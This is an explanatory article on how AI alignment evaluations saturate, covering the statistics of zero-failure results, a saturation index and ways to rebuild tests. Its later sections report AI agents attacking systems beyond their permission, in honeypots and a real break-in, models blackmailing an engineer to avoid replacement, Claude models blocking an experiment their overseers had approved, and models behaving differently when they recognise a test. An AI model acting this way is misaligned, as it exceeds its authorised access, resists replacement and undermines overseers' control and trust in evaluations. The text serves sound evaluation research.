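# Saturated alignment evaluations: how tests become too easy for stronger models, how they are rebuilt, and what rebuilding does to the results

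## What alignment evaluations measure and how they stop being informative

An alignment evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as its developers intend, for example by answering honestly, declining to help with a crime, or keeping to the actions its user has authorised. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in its system card, a long technical document that accompanies the release. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat these results as their main evidence for oversight decisions.

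Most of the tests concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A test that separates one generation of these models from the next often stops doing so within a generation or two, because every new model gets a perfect or near-perfect score. Researchers call this saturation. Evaluators then have to work out whether the models now behave well or the test has become too easy, and whether to replace it. Replacing a test is also risky, because the same model can score much better or much worse on different test cases.

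### Items, graders and scores

An evaluation starts with a set of items, each consisting of a prompt, question or scenario and a rule for what counts as a pass. The model under test responds to each item, a grader applies the rule to each response, and the evaluator combines the verdicts into a score, usually the share of items passed or failed. The grader can be a person, a simple program that looks for a particular result, or another language model with written instructions. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so evaluators often run an item several times. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software developers, calls each attempt a trial.

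OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a typical evaluation. The test items are requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful material or illicit advice. A language model checks each response against the relevant policy. The score, which OpenAI labels not_unsafe, is the share of responses with no unsafe content, so five unsafe responses in a thousand would give 0.995.

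Every such figure reflects the grader's mistakes. If the grader overlooks half of the bad responses and makes no other errors, the reported failure rate is half the true one, and nobody can tell from the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, advises comparing a model grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

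### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The same test items can be used to measure what a model can do (its capability) or what it tends to do (its propensity). If a model is asked to write an e-mail that tricks the reader into giving up a bank password, a convincing e-mail counts as a success in a capability test but a failure in an alignment test, where a refusal is a pass. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other institutions, made this distinction early, separating tests for dangerous capabilities from "alignment evaluations" of a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm.

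For some time, developers could argue that a model was safe simply because it lacked dangerous abilities. A model that did badly on a biology quiz, for example, could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that researchers doubted this argument would last, because models had started to do well on the quizzes. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the case for releasing it has to rest on how it behaves and on the safeguards around it. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models use dangerous tools when under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to behave safely.

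Ability has the simpler mathematics. In a standard statistical model of testing, the probability that a model with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how steeply the probability rises. More ability always helps, but it helps less and less. With a = 1, a model 5 units above an item's difficulty succeeds 99.3% of the time, and a model 7 units above it 99.9% of the time. On 1,000 such items that is the difference between about seven mistakes and one. The same gain of 2 units would lift the score from 50% to 88% if the items matched the weaker model's level. Capability tests saturate in this way, near 100% correct.

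*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that tendencies need a different curve, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. It multiplies two curves of the kind above, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, so that success is likely only between the limits. For example, a model with too little caution helps criminals, while one with too much refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. If an item has no upper limit, the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve. This happens in a test made up only of harmful requests, where extra caution never lowers the score and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Anthropic advises developers to include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

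An alignment test saturates when models fail almost none of its items, and this is harder to deal with than a perfect score on a capability test. A model that answers every question on a capability test has shown that it can answer questions of that difficulty. The usual responses, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), are to write harder benchmarks (standard tests that many groups share) or to keep updating the existing ones. On an alignment test, everyone hopes for zero failures, but a model with rare but serious failures will often get that result too. To make the test harder, evaluators have to use stronger temptations, more ambiguous requests or rarer situations, and then defend the claim that such items matter.

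### One test, three models

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 prompts, each a harmful request that a model should decline, and runs each prompt once on each of three successive models. For simplicity, suppose also that the grader makes no mistakes and that the prompts are independent, so that a failure on one does not make a failure on another more likely.

| Model | Failures in 1,000 | Measured failure rate | True rates compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
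|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20% | 17.6% to 22.6% |
| B | 20 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| C | 0 | 0% | up to 0.3% |

Model A's result is informative because the evaluator knows the failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points and has 200 bad responses to read. If 120 of them are answers to requests disguised as fiction, the developers know to work on how the model handles such requests.

Model B fails a tenth as often, a gap too large for chance to explain. But the results already give less detail about its failures. If the prompts are split into ten categories of 100 and Model B fails four in one category, its true failure rate there could be anything from about 1% to 10%. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If a successor failed 12 prompts, that would be a 40% reduction, but an evaluator comparing only the two totals could not rule out chance.

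Model C passes all 1,000 prompts. The evaluator can still conclude that it is better than Model B on these prompts, since a model with a true failure rate of 2% would almost never pass them all. But the result doesn't show that Model C never fails, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have a 5% chance of the same result. The limit in the table comes from this calculation. If the prompts were a representative sample from a service with a million conversations a day, the result would be compatible with as many as 3,000 failures a day.

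The trouble starts with the next model. Suppose that Model C really fails once in 1,000 prompts and that its successor, Model D, fails once in 2,000. Model D is twice as safe. Model C has a 37% chance of a clean result and Model D a 61% chance, so both may well score zero, and then the evaluator has no grounds for ranking them. Kaur gives a formula for the number of prompts that would be enough:

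n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Here p is the higher failure rate, r is the lower rate divided by the higher, and τ is the probability of a clean result (no failures) at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. With p = 0.001, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a test needs about 4,600 prompts before a clean result is ten times as probable from a model like D as from a model like C. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so the rarest harms are beyond any test of practical size.

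The old test is now useful only for detecting when a new model does worse than an earlier one. If Model D fails 15 prompts that Model C passed, something has gone wrong in Model D's training. Anthropic recommends keeping such tests for this purpose, as regression suites, and looking elsewhere for evidence of improvement.

### What zero failures can mean

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest observed on the test. If the scores are that close but well short of the limit, they call this stagnation. By their own index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. They do not treat saturation as a fault in itself, because it can mean either that the models have mastered the task or that the test can no longer measure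 differences between them.

Mastering an alignment test would mean that models no longer misbehave in the situations the test represents. But their measured rate of misbehavior can also fall to zero for several less desirable reasons.

The prompts may be crude. Few current models will answer a blunt request for a bomb recipe, but their refusals are weak evidence of how they would handle a request made in pieces over a long conversation. The evaluator may also have run each prompt too few times. A model that fails on a prompt one time in ten will pass a single run 90% of the time and all three of three runs 73% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) supports this point. It found that failures clustered on a small subset of prompts, so a model looked safe after a few runs unless the set included one of them. The grader may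 miss some bad responses. If it catches only half of them, the limit for Model C doubles from 0.3% to about 0.6%. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour.

Training can also produce a zero. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* discusses a procedure in which developers run the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and use the results to steer the training. This procedure ensures that any version they release will pass most of the tests, so nostalgebraist doubts that passing is still evidence of alignment. The objection is strongest for behaviour outside the tests, since a clean result still shows that training removed the failures the items could detect.

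*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) lists what a reader needs to know to interpret a 0% failure rate in a system card: the number of trials, the rule for sampling them, the behaviour that counted as a failure and the standard of error.

### Letting models' responses decide which items count

An evaluator who thinks a test isn't sensitive enough can choose new items based on how particular models respond to them. This is called model-specific curation, and evaluators do it in two ways, for different reasons.

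One way is to build a single shared set from earlier models' failures. The evaluator runs a large pool of prompts through an existing model, called the filter model, and keeps only the prompts it gets wrong as a test for every later model. This is called adversarial filtering. Suppose the pool holds 5,000 new prompts and Model B, the filter model, still fails 2% of them. Those 100 prompts become the new test, so Model B's failure rate on it is 100% by construction when measured on the run that selected them.

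OpenAI did something similar when it judged the set of forbidden requests in its GPT-5 card "relatively saturated". It built the replacement, Production Benchmarks, around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. In its later card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic.

The other way is to give each tested model a separate set of questions. Some verdicts depend on a fact about the model. For example, a false answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, so an evaluator of honesty may first find the questions on which the model holds a stable belief and then test for lying only on those. These questions are eligible for that model but may be ineligible for another. Suppose Model X has 800 eligible questions and lies on 80 (10%), while Model Y has 500 and lies on 40 (8%). Each rate fairly describes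 one model on its own questions, but comparing the rates is doubtful because Model Y may be less prone to lying, or its eligible questions may be less likely to prompt lies.

A shared set makes a test difficult again. Separate sets prevent ignorance from being counted as dishonesty, but they do not necessarily make the test harder.

### The order of decisions

When scores on an alignment test stop moving, the evaluator first has to check whether the test is saturated, and then find the cause. The top models may instead be stuck well below the test's limit, or their scores may still differ by more than chance. Anthropic's rule is that nobody takes a score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the test and read some transcripts, the full records of what the model did. If the grader is faulty, the evaluator needs to repair it, because new items would only hide the fault.

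If the items and the grader are sound, the evaluator can try to get more information from the existing test, for instance by running each item more times or using finer grades than pass and fail. This usually takes less work than building a new test and keeps the old results comparable. If it doesn't work, the evaluator has to choose among a harder set of items shared by all models, a separate set of eligible items for each model, and a supply of generated or regularly refreshed items. Researchers who study oversight (how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones) face a similar choice about the tasks in their experiments.

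A new test also needs a link to the old one. The evaluator can run some of the same models on both versions and keep some items, called anchor items, unchanged. Without this link, no one can judge whether a change in the score came from the models or the test, or how much progress in alignment the change is evidence of. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers write down their rules for revising and retiring a benchmark while designing it, before the top models' scores become indistinguishable.

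## How to tell that an evaluation is saturated

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition of saturation into a "saturation index" that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their scores on one benchmark. The index compares the gap between the best models' scores with the gap that chance alone could produce.

### The saturation index

The calculation starts with the five highest scores on the benchmark, written as shares of items passed, from s₁ for the best model to s₅ for the fifth. Akhtar and colleagues chose five because most of their benchmarks had results for only five to seven recent, strong models. Using fewer scores made the index less stable, and using more would have brought in outdated models.

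The next step is to estimate how far a score might move if the test had contained other items of the same kind. For a score s, this standard error is

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff)

The effective sample size, n_eff, would ordinarily be the number of items, n, but the index uses the square root of n. The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full n, the largest ones would have such small errors that they would hardly ever count as saturated.

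The evaluator then combines the errors of the first and fifth scores, divides the gap between the scores by the combined error, and converts the resulting ratio R into an index between 0 and 1:

SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

index = exp(−R²)

If the top five models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. An index of at least 0.9 counts as very high saturation, at least 0.7 as high, at least 0.3 as moderate, at least 0.01 as low, and anything smaller as very low.

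Suppose the best model passes 99% of 2,000 items and the fifth-best passes 97%. The square root of 2,000 is about 44.7, so SE_Δ is √((0.0099 + 0.0291) / 44.7), or 0.0295. R is 0.02 / 0.0295, or 0.68, which gives an index of about 0.63. This counts as moderate saturation, close to the threshold for high.

When the formula uses all 2,000 items, SE_Δ shrinks to 0.0044, R rises to 4.5, and the index drops to about one in a billion. This second result is consistent with the failure counts. One model failed 20 items and the other 60, and two equally good models would almost never differ by that much.

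Arguably, n should be reduced because test items often resemble one another. Kaur describes the standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in a family of similar items and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 2,000 items would count as about 1,050, and R would still be 3.3. Reducing the count to 45 would require families of at least 45 items each, even if the model always passed or failed each family as a whole.

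When Akhtar and colleagues used the full n instead of its square root as the sample size in their formula, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how tightly the top scores cluster, but a label such as "high" depends heavily on the sample size in the formula.

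The same thing happens with the five benchmarks the study describes in detail. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with √n | R with n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
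| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | under 0.001 |

But the categories don't work with the full n. If five models were equally good, chance would still put the best about 1.6 standard errors above the fifth on average, because the calculation compares the highest and lowest of the five scores. That gives an index of about 0.07, or "low saturation", for models that don't differ. With the full n, R itself is a better measure. Among five equally good models, R exceeds about 2.7 only 5% of the time. By this standard, MATH-500 and LiveBench could not separate their top models, LiveCodeBench barely could, and the other two clearly could.

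### Saturation and stagnation in numbers

The index doesn't measure how far the top score is from a perfect one. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so every benchmark automatically meets the second half of the definition. LiveBench has a higher index than MATH-500, although its best models scored only about 79%, compared with 99% on MATH-500. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnating, but it still falls in their "very high saturation" category. Readers need the top score as well as the index to tell stagnation from near-perfect performance.

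Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, plotted the index against the top score for benchmarks in mathematics, programming, question answering and writing. Every mathematics benchmark with a high index had a near-perfect top score. Six of the seven writing benchmarks also had a high index, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to good writing depending partly on taste, which no model can work out from the prompt. The writing results need some caution because the error formula assumes that a score is a simple average over items. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that scores from a judge need their own estimate of error, which affects the many alignment tests that a language model grades.

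Simpler measures have other problems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as saturated when the best score passes 90%. But a model that scores 90% on an alignment test still fails one item in ten, and a test with 1,000 items can easily distinguish a model that passes 91% of them from one that passes 96%. The paper also defines saturation as the standard deviation of scores among models of the same period approaching zero. This definition is closer to measuring whether the test can still distinguish between models, but random error in each score keeps the standard deviation above zero even when the models are equally good.

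### What the survey of 60 benchmarks found

For the survey, Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that were in regular use and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark. Of the 29 with an index of at least 0.7, 14 reached 0.9. In a regression that included the properties together, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so.

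The survey provides only weak evidence that benchmarks become saturated with age. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had a saturation index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own. The survey also compared different benchmarks at one point in time, so the older ones may have been easier from the start.

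Part of the effect of test size comes from the formula. The same two scores, 99% and 97%, give an index of 0.80 on 500 items, 0.63 on 2,000 and 0.40 on 8,000. A larger test can separate models better, but a regression on this index would find an effect of size even if scores were unrelated to test size.

Many evaluators keep their test items secret so that developers can't train on them, but the survey found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. In their slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar and colleagues claim that private test sets have "no protective effect" against saturation once the general character of the items becomes known. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to settle whether secrecy helps. If each had the same 48% chance of saturation as the whole sample, all four would escape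 it about 7% of the time. On this simple count, even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% standard for significance.

The survey also mostly covers capability tests. Its closest equivalents to alignment tests are TruthfulQA, AIR-Bench (a set of harmful requests organised by risks named in regulations and company policies) and RewardBench, which tests the models that score answers during training. Developers' internal alignment tests usually have no leaderboard, so an evaluator may have only a few successive models from one company to compare.

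### Looking below the average

An evaluator in this position can count saturated items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* calls an item saturated if the k strongest models in a reference group all answer it correctly, and tries values of k from 3 to 8. A larger k leaves fewer saturated items, and it also reduced the advantage of the paper's preferred comparison method, so the report should state k. In the example with 2,000 items, the best model failed 20 and the fifth failed 60. Both therefore passed at least 1,920 items (96%), which contributed nothing to the comparison between them.

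Another check is to repeat, on stronger models, comparisons that the test used to settle. *SimGuide* (2026) did this with a benchmark for agents that plan around a user's preferences. The benchmark resolved all five comparisons between methods on Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model. It resolved three on GPT-4o and only two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where four of the six methods earned a perfect score on most tasks. The paper recommends publishing the number of tasks with a perfect score next to the average.

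Equal averages can also hide different behaviour. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that one subject can dominate the overall score, as biology does in a school science test called ARC-Easy. Suppose two models each fail 12 of 1,000 prompts on an alignment test. One model's failures are all among the 100 prompts about medicine, and the other's are all among the 100 that use a fictional story. Their overall scores are identical, but the test has found a large difference between them.

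### Tests that end at zero failures

The index stops being useful when all five models pass every item. The standard errors are then zero, so R becomes zero divided by zero. Akhtar and colleagues then add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the index 1 whether the test had 20 items or 20,000. But 20,000 passes are much stronger evidence than 20, and measuring how much stronger requires a different calculation.

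The calculation is the one behind the 95% upper limit of 0.3% for Model C, which passed all 1,000 prompts. A model with failure rate p passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n, and the limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact limits and the number of failures each would allow in a million similar uses.

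| Prompts, with no failures | 95% upper limit | Failures allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate, because a model that passes 1,000 prompts might never fail. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper-Pearson method, the standard exact calculation, always gives a lower limit of zero when a sample contains no harmful output. Evaluators need to say which kind of limit they report. The usual two-sided 95% interval has an upper limit of about 3.7/n, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

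Kaur calculates how well a result of no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, distinguishes between models with different failure rates. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get this result as one that fails 1% of the time. With failure rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to get it.

The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are independent. Running 200 prompts five times each produces 1,000 responses, but if the model tends to respond to a given prompt the same way each time, these count as fewer than 1,000 independent trials. The limit is then between 0.3% and 1.5%. Kaur found this ambiguity in the documentation for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. This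 gives a failure rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response, which is what users would experience, can't be calculated because the document doesn't give the number of bad responses.

A claim about "a million similar uses" also depends on those uses resembling the test prompts. Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is expected because most people don't ask for anything harmful, and the test prompts may still resemble those of real attackers. But if a model fails mostly in conversations that the test doesn't cover, a clean result puts no limit on its failure rate in actual use.

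An evaluator can still reach a decision by setting the highest acceptable failure rate before the test and comparing the upper limit with it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) did this when it checked whether an automated evaluation method would report a signal where none existed. It found no false signals in 20 components, which put the upper limit on the false-signal rate at 13.9%. The method passed because this was below the preset tolerance of 20%. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would not have been enough to pass.

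### Saturated, stagnant or merely too small

A test can also fail to separate models because it has too few items. *PresenceBench* (2026) compared chatbots with and without an added policy for adapting to the user's state. Responses fell below a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases with the policy and 1 of 72 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116), and the paper does not claim that the policy caused harm. If the measured rates of 8.3% and 1.4% were the true rates, a test with 150 to 180 cases per condition would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

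Many safety tests are too small for the comparisons people want to make. According to Kaur, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. The largest of eight well-known test sets, with 2,100 questions, has a 59% chance of detecting that difference, and AdvBench has a 23% chance.

Before labeling an evaluation saturated or not, the evaluator has to decide what difference between models would matter, such as a halving of the failure rate. If the top models' scores differ by more than chance would explain, the test still distinguishes them. If they don't, whether the test is saturated depends on how high the top scores are and on whether more items of the same kind could reveal a difference that matters.

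| Verdict | Top scores | More items of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated | Near the limit | Would reveal no difference that matters, or would have to be more numerous than anyone can run |
| Stagnant | Well short of the limit | Would not help, because the test could already detect a difference that matters |
| Too small | Anywhere | Would reveal a difference that matters, if one exists, at an affordable cost |

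LiveBench, for example, could detect gaps of about five percentage points or more among its top five models. If smaller gaps matter to the evaluator, the benchmark is too small. Otherwise, it is stagnant. The test that could not rank Models C and D is saturated for most purposes, because an evaluator would need about 37,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of telling them apart. A test with 20 prompts and no failures is too small, because 300 prompts would be easy to run and, if there were still no failures, would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 14% to 1%.

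## Finding out why the scores stopped moving

Once an evaluator has ruled out faulty items and graders, a near-perfect alignment score has four main explanations. The model may really behave better than its predecessors. Its developers may have trained it on the test or on close variants. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere. Or it may pass because it is more capable, with no change in how it tends to behave. Several of these can be true of the same model.

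The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but each predicts different results on other tests. If behaviour has improved, failures should also become rarer in unfamiliar situations and in ordinary use. If the developers trained on the test, failures should become rarer only in situations like those in the training data. If the model recognises the test, failures should return when the test is harder to recognise. If ability explains the score, two equally able models should get about the same result, even if one is a generation older.

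### OpenAI's honeypot evaluation

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a perfect score on a test of whether a model attacks computer systems it has no permission to access. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an attack rate of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and 0.0% for Astra.

The evaluation uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark for hacking. Each problem gives an AI agent (a model that works through a task with tools such as a command line) a vulnerable program to break into. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI hid a second flag outside the target, in the infrastructure around the test. One hiding place was a software package registry with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator. Stealing this flag takes about as much work as solving an easier ExploitGym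 problem, so it tempts an agent that can't solve its assigned problem. Security researchers call such a trap a honeypot. OpenAI developed the evaluation after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems in July 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. The launch post may count only successful attacks, while the card counts every substantial attempt. On 22 September, OpenAI added results from an updated version of the test to the card, and they fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, a gap similar to the one between the post's and the card's figures. Astra made no attempts in either version of the test.

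On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but did not explain how the tests related to Astra's training. OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to explain this for three tests of whether models respect restrictions.

| Test | Relation to Astra's training | GPT-5.6 Sol failures | Astra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Review: a second model has just blocked the agent's command as unsafe | OpenAI built the test after training ended | 5% | 0% |
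| Warnings: the agent meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error | OpenAI built the test after training ended | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident and made no training environments to target it, but penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks | 55.4% | 0% |

Astra can't have trained on the items in the first two tests, because they didn't exist yet. The claim about the honeypot rules out only deliberate practice on honeypots built for this test. Astra did learn from penalties for similar misconduct, and the zero on the honeypot is evidence that this learning carried over to a new situation. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the training tasks resembled the honeypot.

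### Whether ability alone raised the score

Astra solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems. In nearly all the remaining cases, it failed and still left the honeypot alone. A model that is better at hacking has less reason to cheat because it can solve more problems, but that can explain only a few of the cases in which Astra didn't cheat.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that OpenAI released later in September, allow a better check. The table shows each model's highest success rate on the full ExploitGym benchmark and its behaviour on the updated honeypot test.

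| Model | ExploitGym problems solved | Honeypot attacks attempted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 11.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 0% |

Attacks don't rise or fall steadily with ability. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Sol roughly equal to GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking, yet GPT-6 Sol never attacked the honeypot, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so more than half the time. Weakness at hacking alone doesn't explain the GPT-6 models' zero scores either. The test counts attempts whether or not they succeed, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model of the older generation, made one in 19.7% of cases. The change came with the GPT-6 generation, whose models share the same types of data and training.

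Evaluators seldom have such a well-matched pair of models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used a more general check, measuring how strongly safety benchmark scores correlated with general capability and training compute. Across dozens of chat models, many of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. "Safetywashing" is their name for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

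A simple version of the check ranks the models twice, by general capability and by safety score, and calculates a rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only by swapping one pair of neighbours, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. With only three models, unrelated rankings would agree perfectly one time in six, so a developer comparing three successive models learns very little from the calculation.

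The calculation also requires scores that still differ between models. If every recent model passes every item, the evaluator has to use older models or an earlier, harder version of the test.

A high correlation doesn't prove that ability produced the safety score, because developers tend to improve safety training and ability at the same time. Comparing models that differ in ability but had the same safety training can separate the two effects. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a test with random grades would also have one.

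The answer also varies between tests. An honesty test that counts every false answer as a failure partly measures knowledge, so more capable models should do better on it. The honeypot results look more like those of *PropensityBench*, where capability and safe behaviour were largely unrelated.

### Training on the test and on close variants

The standard check for contamination is to test the model on new items that it can't have seen. OpenAI did this with ExploitBench, a capability benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, but information about the flaws might have been in both models' training data. On a new set of flaws from June to August 2026, the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. A later appendix to the system card reports 31.5% for Astra.

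Part of this drop may come from the new flaws being harder to exploit rather than from contamination. An evaluator can estimate that part by testing an older model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If the older model's score dropped by 20 points and the newer one's by 60, difficulty would explain roughly 20 points and prior exposure could explain the other 40.

Alignment tests are vulnerable even if no item leaks, because practice in similar situations can teach a model the expected behaviour. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios, where a model works as an agent in a fictional company. In the best-known one, the model can avoid replacement by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. Anthropic tested 16 models in 2025, and models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases, according to a summary by the programmer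 Simon Willison. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation. Anthropic also described experiments on how different kinds of training affect such scores. The failure rates below are for three honeypot scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

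| Training data | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Close variants of the test, with responses in which the model resisted temptation | 15% |
| The same variants, with responses rewritten to include reasoning about values | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 3% |

The last dataset was much less similar to the test and about 28 times smaller than the set of variants, yet it improved the score just as much. It also improved results on a separate, broader alignment assessment. Training on prompts very similar to the test could reduce blackmail without improving results on that assessment.

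Two released models show the same pattern. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 had a perfect score. The two models were almost indistinguishable on this test, but in situations far from its training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

The scenarios had also become famous. News stories described the blackmail test in detail from mid-2025, so later models' training data could have included those stories without developers choosing to add them. The test may have been partly meant to attract attention. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something visceral. A scenario chosen for that reason is more likely to be memorable than to be typical of real use.

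New scenarios still produce failures. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI company whose staff had overruled the agent's objections to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. In each case the model told the team what it had done, which makes the fault milder than blackmail. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave, so these rates can't be treated as a continuation of the 2025 figures. But they show that a perfect score on the old scenarios didn't guarantee good behavior in every conflict between an agent and its employer.

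Astra's record is similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a new test from difficult hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 simulated runs (12%), Astra went beyond the challenge, for example by trying to insert malicious code into outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The honeypot also relied on an unstated boundary, but Astra never crossed that one.

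### Evaluation awareness

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second model read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and count how often that reasoning mentions a possible test. The table gives some results from 2026.

| Setting | Model | Voiced awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
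| The real coding work behind the simulation | Several OpenAI models | 0.76% |
| Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
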